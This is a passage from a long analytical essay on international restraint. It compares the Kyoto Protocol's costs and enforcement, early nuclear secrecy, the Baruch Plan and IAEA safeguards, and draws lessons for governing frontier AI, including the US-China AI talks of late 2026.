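The European Community made a more serious attempt. It promised in 1990 to bring its emissions back to that year's level by 2000, and its Commission proposed a carbon tax that would start at the equivalent of $3 on a barrel of oil and rise to $10. According to Barrett (1998), in *Political Economy of the Kyoto Protocol*, the Community then exempted the industries that used the most energy, for fear that foreign competitors would gain on them. It later made the whole tax conditional on the United States and Japan adopting the same one, which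 had no chance of happening.

In 1992 governments signed the Framework Convention on Climate Change, which included the aim of returning to earlier emission levels but did not bind anyone to it, largely because the United States resisted numerical limits. Five years later the US Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution against any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or bind rich countries without binding developing ones in the same period. Even the Montreal Protocol had given poorer countries extra time, so, as Sunstein observes, the Senate was close to saying that the United States should promise nothing.

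The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 required industrial countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to about 5 per cent below the 1990 level, on average, between 2008 and 2012. The target was a 7 per cent cut for the United States, 6 per cent for Japan and 8 per cent for the European Union. Developing countries had no targets, an arrangement the US Senate had warned against.

Several of the promises would cost less than they seemed to. Russia only had to keep its emissions at or below their 1990 level. They were already 30 per cent lower because its economy had collapsed, so it would have spare permits to sell. Germany's emissions had fallen by 10 per cent after reunification with the East. The United States, where emissions were still growing, faced the largest cost. President Clinton's government signed the treaty in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate, and President Bush rejected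 it in 2001.

### A bad bargain on paper

Sunstein uses Nordhaus and Boyer's work to estimate, in billions of 1990 dollars, what compliance would have been worth to the United States.

| | Kyoto in force | United States complies alone |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the United States | 12 | 0 |
| Cost to the United States | 325 | 325 |
| Net benefit | −313 | −325 |
| Benefit for each dollar of cost | about 4 cents | nothing |

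Cutting emissions alone would not have benefited the United States, because American cuts by themselves would have had no noticeable effect on the damage it suffered. Under Kyoto, it would have lost $313 billion even if every other country had complied, whereas it was expected to gain substantially from the Montreal cuts even if no other country did. On these numbers, Kyoto was not a prisoner's dilemma for the United States, because it was better off if no country made the cuts than if every country did.

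The benefit was tiny because, by Nordhaus and Boyer's estimate, the treaty would have reduced warming by only 0.03 °C by 2100. It left out the countries whose emissions were growing fastest, required only small cuts from the others, and could not affect the CO2 already in the air. The figures therefore count against Kyoto rather than against climate treaties in general, and Sunstein himself thinks that a better agreement, with developing countries in it, would be in the world's interest.

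The cost depended heavily on emissions trading, which lets a company that can cut emissions cheaply sell its unused permits to one that can't. Nordhaus and Boyer estimated the cost to the United States at $852 billion with no trading between countries, $325 billion with trading among industrial countries and $91 billion with worldwide trading. The worldwide cost fell from $217 billion with industrial-country trading to $59 billion with worldwide trading. Sunstein gives the worldwide benefit as $96 billion. If the benefit was the same in both cases, the cuts would have been a net loss to the world with trading only among industrial countries, but a net gain with worldwide trading.

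Barrett was more hopeful in 1998 for a similar reason. The Clinton administration estimated that, with full participation and the cheapest possible cuts, removing the last ton needed to meet the targets would cost between $14 and $23. Most estimates of the damage done by a ton were about as high. Barrett also warned that the actual cost could be ten times greater if countries stayed out or could not trade freely.

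Even if worldwide emissions trading had made cuts cheaper, the United States would have paid $91 billion for a benefit of $12 billion. Orszag and Dinan (2008), then at the Congressional Budget Office, raised this objection to Sunstein's hope that such trading might gain American support. Trading lowers the total cost of cuts, but it does much less to change which countries benefit from a cooler climate.

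### How far to trust the figures

Magraw considers cost-benefit analyses of Kyoto "so speculative and incomplete as to be meaningless". He argues that nobody could estimate the probability of a catastrophe or put a sensible price on a lost culture or a ruined ecosystem. Cost forecasts were hardly more reliable. An early Clinton administration analysis put the average family's extra energy costs at $70 to $110 a year, while an industry-funded study put the cost at $2,700 per household.

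Some of his objections go too far, such as his claim that cost-benefit analysis cannot deal with harm to third parties because it relies on market prices. Climate economists spend much of their time estimating harm that has no market price. He is more convincing on Kyoto's place in a longer process. Developing countries had refused to accept limits until rich countries, which had caused most of the problem, showed that they would cut their own emissions. Part of Kyoto's value was therefore the chance that it would lead to a larger treaty. The $12 billion figure leaves out that chance.

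American benefits would have had to be about 27 times larger than estimated to cover a cost of $325 billion, or nearly eight times larger to cover $91 billion. An eightfold underestimate is quite possible in a forecast about the next century, but a 27-fold one would require a good deal more to go wrong at once.

The *Stern Review*, which the economist Nicholas Stern wrote for the British government in 2006, reached the opposite conclusion about climate action in general. It estimated that unchecked warming would cost the world between 5 and 20 per cent of its GDP, while strong action would cost around 1 per cent a year. Much of the disagreement with Nordhaus comes from Stern's very low discount rate, and climate data cannot settle whether he was right to use it. Stern was also answering a different question, since strong global action can be well worth its cost to the world even if a weak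 treaty is not worth its cost to the United States.

Magraw doubts that such calculations decided American policy. Congress disliked regulation, the Bush administration had close ties to the oil industry, and ratifying a treaty takes two-thirds of the senators present. When one of Magraw's staff asked Bush in 2001 why he would not sign up to Kyoto, Bush reportedly answered that "it wouldn't be cool". Sunstein claims only that senators had a rough sense of high costs and low benefits, not that they had read Nordhaus. The two explanations are fairly compatible, because an oil lobby wins more easily when most politicians believe the national interest favors the same policy.

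### Why a climate treaty has to enforce itself

There is no world government to make countries join a treaty, so the treaty itself has to make joining worthwhile. Barrett's theory explains why this is so hard for carbon dioxide, as an example with invented figures shows.

Suppose that each of ten countries can cut its emissions at a cost of 3.5, and each country's cut is worth 1 to every country, including itself. If all ten make cuts, each receives 10 and pays 3.5, for a net gain of 6.5. A country that leaves the agreement still benefits from the other nine cuts and pays nothing, so it gains 9. The nine could threaten to stop cutting in response, but each would lose its own remaining gain of 5.5 by doing so, so the country that left has no reason to believe the threat.

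So countries keep leaving until four members remain, each with a net gain of 0.5. If one of these four left, the other three would each lose 0.5 by continuing, so they would stop and the leaver would gain nothing. The treaty is therefore stable at four members, and the six outsiders gain 4 each. The ten countries gain 26 in total, but they could have gained 65.

Cheating on a treaty is a smaller problem than leaving it. The worst a cheating country can do is behave as if it had left, so a penalty severe enough to keep countries in the treaty will also make them comply. Barrett concludes that free riding is the real limit on cooperation.

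He later set out three things a climate treaty must do at the same time: attract nearly all countries, make them comply, and require large cuts. Negotiators can easily get one by giving up another. Almost every country joined the Framework Convention, and all members complied, because it required no cuts. After the United States left Kyoto, Canada and Japan insisted on generous credit for their forests before ratifying, so the treaty kept them as members by requiring smaller cuts in their emissions.

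Kyoto's main penalty was close to useless. A country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But each country had to agree to its own next limit, so an offender could insist on a looser one. It could also miss the next limit and carry the shortfall forward, or leave the treaty. By 2005 Canada's emissions were about 30 per cent over its target, and in 2011 it announced its withdrawal. The countries that stayed did meet their targets, which was better than Sunstein and Barrett had feared, though a recession and purchased permits helped.

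Barrett contrasts this with the World Trade Organization, where the injured party punishes the violator. In 2002 the United States put illegal tariffs on foreign steel. The European Union prepared retaliatory tariffs on goods such as Florida oranges, shortly before an election in which Florida mattered. Bush dropped the steel tariffs before the European ones took effect.

Trade penalties had also worked for CFCs, but they are harder to use for carbon. The CFC penalties covered a short list of chemicals and products, and each member had a good reason to impose them, since they kept production from moving abroad. Making nearly any traded product emits some carbon dioxide, and inspecting the product doesn't reveal how much. Two identical steel bars from the same country can differ greatly in emissions, depending on how the mills got their electricity. A border tax based on average emissions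 would therefore be crude. A broad ban on trade with countries outside the treaty would be simple, but so costly to the countries imposing it that few would believe the threat, and the target might start a trade war.

A narrower version may work. Since January 2026 the European Union has applied a carbon charge to imports of steel, cement, aluminium and a few other basic goods whose emissions are comparatively easy to calculate. The charge protects European producers from leakage but doesn't stop free riding, because a country can pay it on exports to Europe and keep burning coal for everything else.

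Barrett proposed breaking the problem into separate agreements for different gases and industries, each with suitable enforcement. Governments later did this for HFCs through the Kigali Amendment. CO2 itself is much harder to split up this way.

### Paris, cheap solar power and record emissions

The Paris Agreement of 2015 replaced Kyoto's approach with one in which each country writes its own pledge, reports on its progress and is supposed to offer a stronger pledge every five years. No country faces a penalty for missing its target. Nearly every government joined, as Barrett's theory would predict for a treaty that lets each member decide how much to do.

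Paris also set a shared goal of keeping warming well below 2 °C. In 1998, Barrett warned against binding members to a collective target of this kind, because if one country quit, the others would have to cut more to make up for it, which would reward quitting. Paris avoids this problem only because it does not require any country to make up the shortfall.

The United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026, the same month the Trump administration announced that it would leave the Framework Convention too. A company deciding whether to build a plant that will run for 40 years can't rely much on American promises that change with each president.

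The substitutes for fossil fuels that were missing in 1997 are now available. Solar panels and lithium-ion batteries both cost roughly 90 per cent less than in 2010. In much of the world, a power company with no interest in the climate may now choose solar because it is the cheapest option to build. Lower costs have probably changed what companies build more than any treaty clause has, because they affect even countries that would never have accepted a binding limit.

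The price of solar power fell because Germany, Japan, China and others subsidised it when it was still expensive, and manufacturers learned to make it cheaply as their orders grew. The early subsidies would have looked foolish on a calculation like the one for Kyoto, because one country's panels do almost nothing for the climate. Sunstein puzzled over a similar case, a 2006 California law to return the state's emissions to their 1990 level by 2020. The law could have no measurable effect on warming, and he called it a gamble that might succeed by forcing new technology. California reached its target four years early. One country's spending can make restraint cheaper for every other country. A test of whether restraint benefits a country acting alone misses this effect because it treats the cost of restraint as fixed.

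Cheaper substitutes have not yet brought emissions down. The world released about 38 billion tonnes of CO2 from fossil fuels and cement in 2025, a record and roughly two-thirds more than in 1990. So far, much of the new solar power has met growing demand instead of replacing coal. It is also hard to separate the effects of treaties from those of subsidies, because targets agreed abroad helped European politicians justify subsidies at home.

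### AI and the rising cost of holding back

Restricting fossil fuels was expensive because whole economies had been built around them. Economies are coming to depend on AI in a similar way, but faster. A firm that hands its customer service to an AI system lets the staff go, rewrites its software and loses the knowledge of how to do the job without AI. Investors who have paid for data centres need the revenue to continue. Each year of adoption therefore adds to the number of people who would lose from a restriction, and evidence of danger strong enough to persuade them may arrive only after they depend on AI.

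In one respect, AI is easier to limit than carbon dioxide. CO2 does harm through the everyday use of machines that people already own, so a government has to change that use. The danger of losing control of AI comes mostly from systems more capable than today's. A limit on training new systems would leave existing services running, so the economy would give up expected growth rather than something it already relies on. That loss is much easier to bear, although investors who have paid in advance for the growth may disagree. Misuse of AI is more like carbon dioxide, because people can do harm with the systems they have now.

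Fear of foreign rivals is likely to matter even more for AI than it did for carbon. Studies of Kyoto that Barrett cites predicted that for every 100 tons cut by industrial countries, emissions elsewhere would rise by 5 to 10 tons. Fear of even this small increase helped weaken the European carbon tax. With AI, countries worry about losing military power as well as factories, and developers can raise that worry even if a rule would move little work abroad. A useful reply is to ask how much of the restricted work could move. Training a frontier system takes chips and expertise that few countries have, while running a copied model takes far less.

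The European Union, China and several American states already have separate laws on AI. Early carbon taxes suggest that such a patchwork will be weakest where competition is strongest. Countries that adopted these taxes charged the lowest rates to energy-intensive exporters, whose emissions mattered most, because those firms could most plausibly threaten to move. The European Union's AI Act similarly leaves out military systems, where rivalry between states is fiercest. Separate laws can still have some effect if they apply to whatever is sold in a large market, wherever the developer is based, but they won't cover a system that its developer keeps for its own use.

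### Two lessons from Kyoto

In *Rules for Robots*, Broughel uses the Kyoto debate to argue against strict limits on AI. He works at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, and takes his method from the last chapter of a book it published in 1997 on the costs of Kyoto. He argues that policy-makers should first ask whether artificial general intelligence is possible, how bad its risks are and whether a remedy is feasible at a reasonable cost. They should then choose between prevention, which means rules imposed from above, and resilience, which means letting markets make society richer and better able to cope with whatever happens.

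Broughel sorts the possible answers into eight scenarios. Resilience is the better choice in four, and either resilience or prevention could be better in the other four. He concludes that resilience should be the default.

The conclusion doesn't follow. Of the four scenarios that favour resilience, two have no danger to prevent and two assume that prevention is impossible, so anyone would reject prevention in them. The argument is about the other four, where the danger is real and something can be done, and his table favours neither prevention nor resilience in those. Counting rows also leaves out how likely each scenario is. And wealth is little help after a disaster that nobody survives.

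Broughel's better argument is that a pause could hold back careful developers while North Korea or a criminal group carried on. This is another form of leakage, in which the work moves to less responsible developers, and anyone proposing a pause has to address it. He also accepts that strict oversight makes sense when a disaster is fairly likely and irreversible.

Broughel's history is weaker. He says that the United States roughly met its Kyoto target without joining the treaty, but he cites only a blog post. The target for 2008 to 2012 was 7 per cent below the 1990 level. In 2005 American emissions were about 16 per cent above that level, according to the official figures that Barrett reproduces. They fell after that, as power companies replaced coal with gas, but between 2008 and 2012 they were still higher than in 1990.

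The climate record can equally support the opposite lesson, that waiting for certainty is expensive. While the science became clearer after 1997, the world built many coal plants. Governments could have spent much more on solar power and batteries in the 1990s, for a small fraction of Kyoto's expected cost, and had cheap substitutes sooner. For AI, this would mean funding research on how to control and test advanced systems, before anyone agrees on limits.

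Such research would spread without a treaty if it also made systems more reliable, because customers would want those systems, as they now want cheap solar power. Methods that make a system safer but less useful would have to be required by law. Coal plants still emit carbon dioxide despite the spread of solar power, and dangerous AI systems would likewise remain a danger if safer ones were sold alongside them.

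### Few developers, but less room for exceptions

Free riding is worst when many parties each contribute a little. Every country emits CO2, and even the United States, with about a fifth of the world's emissions in 2000, could do little alone to limit warming. Frontier AI has far fewer developers. Either the American or the Chinese government could remove a large part of the danger by restraining its own companies, and a deal between the two would cover most of the rest. Each would also be protecting its own people, because an out-of-control AI system would endanger the country that built it, whereas warming does much of its harm in countries that emit little.

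A climate treaty can work reasonably well even if some countries stay out. If countries with 80 per cent of emissions cut them to zero, most of the problem goes away, whatever the others do. An AI agreement that covered 80 per cent of frontier developers might achieve far less, because one dangerous system from the remaining 20 per cent could cause a disaster.

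## Nuclear weapons before 1951: secrecy, rivalry and a failed plan for international control

A nuclear weapon is worth most to a country whose rivals have none, whereas a country that burns coal gets just as much energy if its neighbours burn coal too. This makes restraint much harder for nuclear weapons than for carbon emissions, and the first attempts at it failed. Physicists tried to keep their discoveries from Germany, the United States tried to keep its methods from everyone else, and in 1946 governments discussed handing the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry to an international body. None of this prevented the Soviet Union from testing a bomb in 1949.

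### Szilard asks physicists to keep quiet

In 1933 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had just fled Germany for London, thought of the nuclear chain reaction. If an atom struck by one neutron released two, those could strike two more atoms, and the energy would multiply quickly. According to AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, he had patented the idea and foreseen its use in explosives by 1934. By its account, he had also persuaded the British military to keep the patent secret by 1936, although nobody yet knew of an element that would behave this way.

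In December 1938 chemists in Berlin found that neutrons split uranium. Szilard, by then in New York, saw that a chain reaction would be possible only if the splitting released enough new neutrons. In February 1939 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose Paris laboratory was working on the same question, and suggested that physicists might have to withhold their results. Enrico Fermi, who like Szilard was working at Columbia University, thought a bomb unlikely and disliked secrecy. But he agreed to delay publication after both their groups found the extra neutrons in March. Physicists in Britain were willing to help.

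Joliot-Curie refused, replying that the proposal was reasonable but too late because the American press had already reported similar work. In April his group published an estimate of the number of neutrons released per fission, and within days two physicists in Hamburg told the German war ministry that uranium might make an explosive far more powerful than any other. Szilard and Fermi then published too.

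Katja Grace studied this campaign for MIRI to see whether someone who foresaw a dangerous technology had managed to reduce the risk. According to MIRI's summary of her conclusions, *New report* (2015), the patent neither kept the idea secret nor got the military interested in it. Szilard's later efforts were more successful. He got physicists to withhold many sensitive results and encouraged others to do the same, but the French paper prompted several powers to start weapons programmes. Grace thinks he probably slowed the German project somewhat, though this may not have mattered much because Germany fell far behind for other reasons.

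Joliot-Curie opposed the Nazis and had as much to fear from a German bomb as anyone, but he refused to withhold his results, largely because he thought secrecy had already failed. An assurance game breaks down this way, when one participant doubts that the others will cooperate, and a single laboratory that kept publishing was enough to defeat the plan. Physicists had more success in 1940, when the war had made the danger obvious and American journals agreed to hold back papers on fission. At Szilard's urging, Fermi kept quiet about his finding that pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, which makes it useful in a reactor. German physicists tested impure graphite, got a discouraging result and relied on scarce heavy water instead. A published American figure might have corrected their mistake.

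Szilard wanted to keep the bomb from Germany, not from everyone. He also persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter of 2 August 1939 warning President Roosevelt about German work. According to Physics World's *Leo Szilard*, the letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb. The letter produced a government committee on uranium, but Grace doubts that the committee caused the much larger effort that followed.

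That effort began with the mistaken belief that Germany was a serious competitor. In 1942, the year the Manhattan Project got under way, German officials decided that they could not build a bomb in time to affect the war. The Americans learned this only in late 1944, from papers captured in Strasbourg. By then they had built an industry to make the bomb, and they continued the work.

### How long the American lead lasted

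The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, most of whom did not know what they were making. But the secrecy also drew attention to the research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing work on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

Soviet spies obtained details of the bomb's design from Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that developed it. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team there, described the plutonium weapon in detail to Soviet intelligence before its first test in July 1945. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist at the laboratory, passed on similar information without knowing about Fuchs, so Soviet scientists could check the two accounts against each other. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was nearly a copy of the American plutonium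 weapon.

The American lead lasted four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had expected it to last 15 or 20, and in the summer of 1949 American intelligence still considered 1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. Historians commonly estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two. The Soviet Union spent most of the four years finding uranium and building reactors and processing plants, work that spying could not replace. Britain, whose scientists had worked at Los Alamos, did not test a bomb until 1952.

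Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, points out that teams in many countries knew in advance how much the technology might matter and were trying to build it. Secrecy could hide methods from these teams, but they already knew what to look for. Once the United States had used the bomb, everyone knew that it worked. The American lead therefore depended mostly on how fast a determined rival could build factories, and much less on American secrecy.

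This applies only partly to AI. Fuchs stole instructions for making a weapon, but a spy who copies model weights has the finished product. The thief would still need many chips to run the model at scale, and more chips and skill to train its successor. Theft could erase a lead in a day, but the country with more compute could then build a new one.

### From the Acheson-Lilienthal Report to the Baruch Plan

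Many of the scientists who built the bomb expected the American monopoly to be short and wanted an international agreement before it ended. In early 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior official at the State Department, asked a group of advisers for a plan. David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, led the group, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the former director of Los Alamos, supplied most of the physics.

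Their report started from the problem that plants making fuel for peaceful reactors can also make material for bombs, so an inspector at a nationally owned plant would have to judge what its owners intended. The advisers proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own the uranium mines and run every plant capable of producing bomb material. Countries could operate safer facilities, such as small research reactors, under licence. Any national enrichment plant would then break the rules, whatever its purpose, so inspectors would not have to judge the owners' intentions.

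The Authority would also do its own research because, according to a history by Los Alamos National Laboratory, it would not otherwise know enough to recognise new threats. It would spread its plants among several countries, so that if one government seized those on its soil, the others would have some warning and plants of their own. The report's plan relied mainly on openness and on cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union, and little on punishment.

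President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan to the United Nations. On 14 June 1946, Baruch told the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead", in a speech that Williams (2005) calls revolutionary in its aims and accurate in its fears. But Baruch had changed the plan. He loosened the Authority's ownership of mines and demanded swift penalties for any country that broke the rules, which the great powers could not veto in the Security Council. The United States would give up its bombs only after the control system was working.

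Acheson and Lilienthal thought the penalties pointless because, if a great power seized nuclear plants to make bombs, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, whatever the voting rules were. Baruch reasonably replied that a treaty without punishment is only a promise, and Barrett's criticism of Kyoto supports him. But Barrett also held that members must have reason to believe a threat, and it was hard to believe that a United Nations vote could punish the Soviet Union against its will.

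The offer looked poor to the Soviet Union. It would have to let foreigners inspect its territory, which would show them its factories and military weaknesses, and accept an authority in which America's allies had a majority. It would also lose its veto over punishment. Meanwhile, the United States would keep its bombs. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a LessWrong essay, describes the American side of the bargain as a "pinky promise" to disarm eventually. The United States tested two bombs in the Pacific that July, during the talks.

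The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed reversing the order by banning the bomb first, destroying all stocks within three months and discussing inspection later. The Soviet Union had no bombs to destroy, and the Americans would have had no way of knowing whether it was building any. In December 1946 ten of the twelve countries on the UN commission voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Talks dragged on until the Soviet test in 1949, and the commission dissolved in 1952.

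Baruch's changes probably made failure more certain without causing it. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech, and even the original plan would have required him to abandon it while the Americans kept what they had learned. Truman did not intend to disarm until he was sure that no other country could build nuclear weapons.

### Why greater danger did not produce restraint

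Both governments believed that an arms race could end in a terrible war. An example with invented figures shows why this fear was not enough to prevent one. Each number is the total expected harm to one country, including the risk of war and of defeat.

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds the bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 0 | 60 |
| Country builds the bomb | 5 | 20 |

This is an assurance game, but being the only one without the bomb is so bad that, with these figures, the country should hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is above 89 per cent. If the arms race becomes twice as dangerous, so that the 20 rises to 40, the country still needs to be 80 per cent sure.

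Trust no longer helps if a monopoly is worth having. If being the only country with the bomb brings a net gain of 10 instead of a net loss of 5, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. American officials in 1946 did value their monopoly, as a counterweight to the large Soviet army in Europe.

Restraint becomes easy only when building is about as bad as being left behind. Building nuclear weapons seldom looked that bad, because a bomb in storage is unlikely to destroy the country that made it. An AI system that escapes control might do so, which raises both numbers in the bottom row. If leaders believed that building fast would mean a loss of 60 in either case, they would have no reason to race, which is why Anna Salamon expected cooperation. Leaders who think the chance of losing control is small are in much the same position as Truman and Stalin.

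### What one failure can teach

In *International control of powerful technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied the years 1944 to 1951 for lessons about later technologies. They found that radical schemes for international control can win wide support when a technology threatens everyone's existence, but that this support can be weak or cynical. Governments mostly muddled through without a grand strategy. Public opinion tended to favour cooperation, but the public knew little and could be manipulated. Technical experts mattered a great deal if they understood politics.

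They also suspect that secrecy did harm. Groves, for example, based his forecast on the belief that the Soviet Union lacked good uranium ore, and few people outside his project knew enough to challenge him. Officials who expected the monopoly to last for decades had little reason to make Moscow a better offer.

The study excerpt that AI Safety Fundamentals reprints gives two conditions that made governments willing to consider such extreme ideas: a technology disruptive enough to change what seemed politically possible, and a sense of crisis in world affairs. In 1946 a world war had just ended and a new international organisation had yet to establish its role. AI may meet the first condition but not the second.

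Zaidi and Dafoe present nearly all their lessons as possibilities, and they list ways the next case could differ, such as the lack of a visible disaster before governments try to act. This caution is sensible because the veto, the inspections, the order of disarmament and Stalin's plans all made agreement harder, and a single failed negotiation cannot show which of them was decisive. The episode is better evidence that governments can propose drastic measures than that such proposals must fail.

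### Calls for an AI Manhattan Project

Some American officials have treated the bomb programme as an example to follow for AI. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) cites a 2024 report by a commission that advises Congress on China. The report urged the government to set up a crash programme, modelled on the wartime one, to get advanced AI first. In early 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

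Gibbons, a political scientist who works on nuclear weapons, thinks the comparison is misdirecting policy. A nuclear weapon kills people when a government uses it, and in the United States only the president can order that. The heads of AI companies also make enormous decisions more or less alone, but they decide whether to release a system to the public, and the harm comes later, when some users misuse it maliciously. She quotes two other experts who say that nuclear weapons have no equivalent to the public release of a powerful tool that anyone can use and improve. She thinks the government needs time to deal with these threats, and that the idea of a race makes that time harder to get.

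The case for a state programme is nevertheless stronger than the slogan suggests. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that AI start-ups cannot protect their models from Chinese intelligence and that the government would have to take over the most advanced work. A single programme would also end the race among American companies, each of which now fears that a domestic competitor will gain from any delay. On this view, the purpose of getting ahead is to be able to slow down for safety tests. A country with a two-year lead can spend six months on them and remain ahead, but a two-month lead is too short for that.

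The Manhattan Project gives two reasons to doubt the last step. The Americans did not slow down when they learned that Germany had dropped out, because by then the programme had other purposes and a great deal of money behind it. They also did not use their four-year lead to reach an agreement. A lead makes restraint less risky, but whoever holds it would rather not give it up. An openly declared crash programme could also speed up the other side, since Beijing would know about it at once, whereas Flerov had to infer the American programme from the absence of fission papers in journals.

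Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a version that tries to avoid this. A partnership of companies and allied governments, led by the United States, would be combined with domestic licensing and international bodies modelled on the IAEA and the NPT, all enforced through control of compute. The plan would keep the security and scale of a state programme while giving outsiders rules to join. It would still need China to accept American leadership in some form, much as Baruch asked Stalin to do.

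Any such plan would also have to change who does the work. The Manhattan Project worked for the American government and sold nothing, so Groves could order a laboratory to stop without any shareholder losing money. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google pay for frontier AI largely with private money, which they hope to recover by selling access as widely as possible, and their staff take ideas with them when they move between companies. The American government therefore knows less about what American AI laboratories are doing than Truman knew about his nuclear laboratories. But it can slow half of the race by passing a law that binds American companies, an option Truman did not have with Stalin.

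### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

Washington has so far declined to pass one. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on companies to coordinate the pace of AI development and on governments to cooperate. In November Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that humanity could lose control of superintelligent systems. But President Trump says the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, though he added that "we have to watch it", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. (His administration calls AI "SI", for "super intelligence".)

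The two governments have nonetheless begun to talk about AI. Their negotiators first discussed it during trade consultations in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping then agreed in Washington to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The next exchange is due in November.

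The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and discussed AI, but the formal exchange was a separate meeting. 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan's United Daily News group, gave the date of that separate meeting as 27 November. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month, so it had apparently not yet taken place.

The Shenzhen summit produced one promise. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. VOA notes that this appeared in no written statement. Neither leader wants a machine to start a war for him, so the promise was easy to make. Keeping it would become harder if commanders found that waiting for a human made them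 slower than the enemy, and neither side could easily tell from outside whether the other was keeping its word.

The incident channel also requires little of either government, and it could prevent a serious misunderstanding. If an AI agent built by an American company accidentally broke into a Chinese power grid, Beijing might take it for an attack. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, who says each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese commentary based partly on conversations with people close to the talks, similarly says the two sides must define a major risk, set deadlines for reporting it and decide what happens when someone fails to report. Truman's officials, by contrast, could learn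 about an accident at Los Alamos without a reporting law.

None of this limits what either country may build. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future. He also thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to talk. Chris McGuire, a former White House security official quoted by VOA, thinks the obstacle is that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Both may be right, since the United States can be confident enough to talk while China still has little reason to accept a freeze.

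A joint halt to AI development at today's level would leave China in second place, much as Baruch's timetable would have left the Soviet Union without a bomb while the Americans kept theirs. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report at least offered the weaker side international plants on its own soil. An equivalent for AI might be guaranteed access to chips or to advanced systems that both sides had tested. American policy is moving the other way: on 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

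## Nuclear weapons after 1951: controlled materials, inspection and mutual threat

The nuclear controls that eventually worked required less of governments than the Baruch Plan would have. Countries kept their own reactors and fuel plants, and the five that had tested a weapon before 1967 kept their bombs. International inspectors checked what most other countries did with their nuclear material, while the United States and the Soviet Union counted each other's missiles. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

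### Why control follows the material

A country that wants a bomb has more trouble getting the explosive than the design. Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form a bomb needs, and the rest is chemically identical to it. An enrichment plant must therefore separate the two by their tiny difference in weight, usually by spinning uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges. A bomb can also use plutonium, which forms when uranium sits in a working reactor. A reprocessing plant must then extract it from the spent fuel, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics*. Both routes need large, expensive plants that also have peaceful uses.

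The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, therefore keeps track of the material. Its unit is the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a country might be able to make one bomb. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) hosts a copy of the agency's glossary, which gives these values:

| Material | Significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg |
| Uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (20 per cent or more) | 25 kg |
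| Uranium-235 in less enriched uranium | 75 kg |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes |

The values allow for material lost in manufacture. Critics think they are still too high, because a skilled designer could build a weapon with less. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* cites a proposal to cut the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium about eightfold, to roughly 1 kg and 3 kg. Inspectors would then have to measure more precisely and visit more often.

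### One round of inspection

A government first declares its nuclear plants and the material in each. Inspectors then check that the buildings match the declared design and that no hidden pipe leads to another room.

The operator then adds deliveries to the opening stock, subtracts shipments, and compares the result with what is there. The two figures should match exactly for whole fuel rods, but they never quite do for liquids and powders. If a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its measurements are off by 1 per cent, 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, could go missing and look like ordinary error.

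Seals and cameras help to close this gap. A seal on a container shows whether anyone has opened it since the last visit, and cameras record anything large moving through the storage hall. Inspectors return to compare the operator's books with the government's reports. They count items, weigh containers, measure radiation, and send samples to a laboratory. They also wipe surfaces for dust, because a few particles of uranium can reveal undeclared enrichment. Inspectors visit more often when a material could be made into a bomb more quickly. For separated plutonium, the agency aims to detect a loss within about a month.

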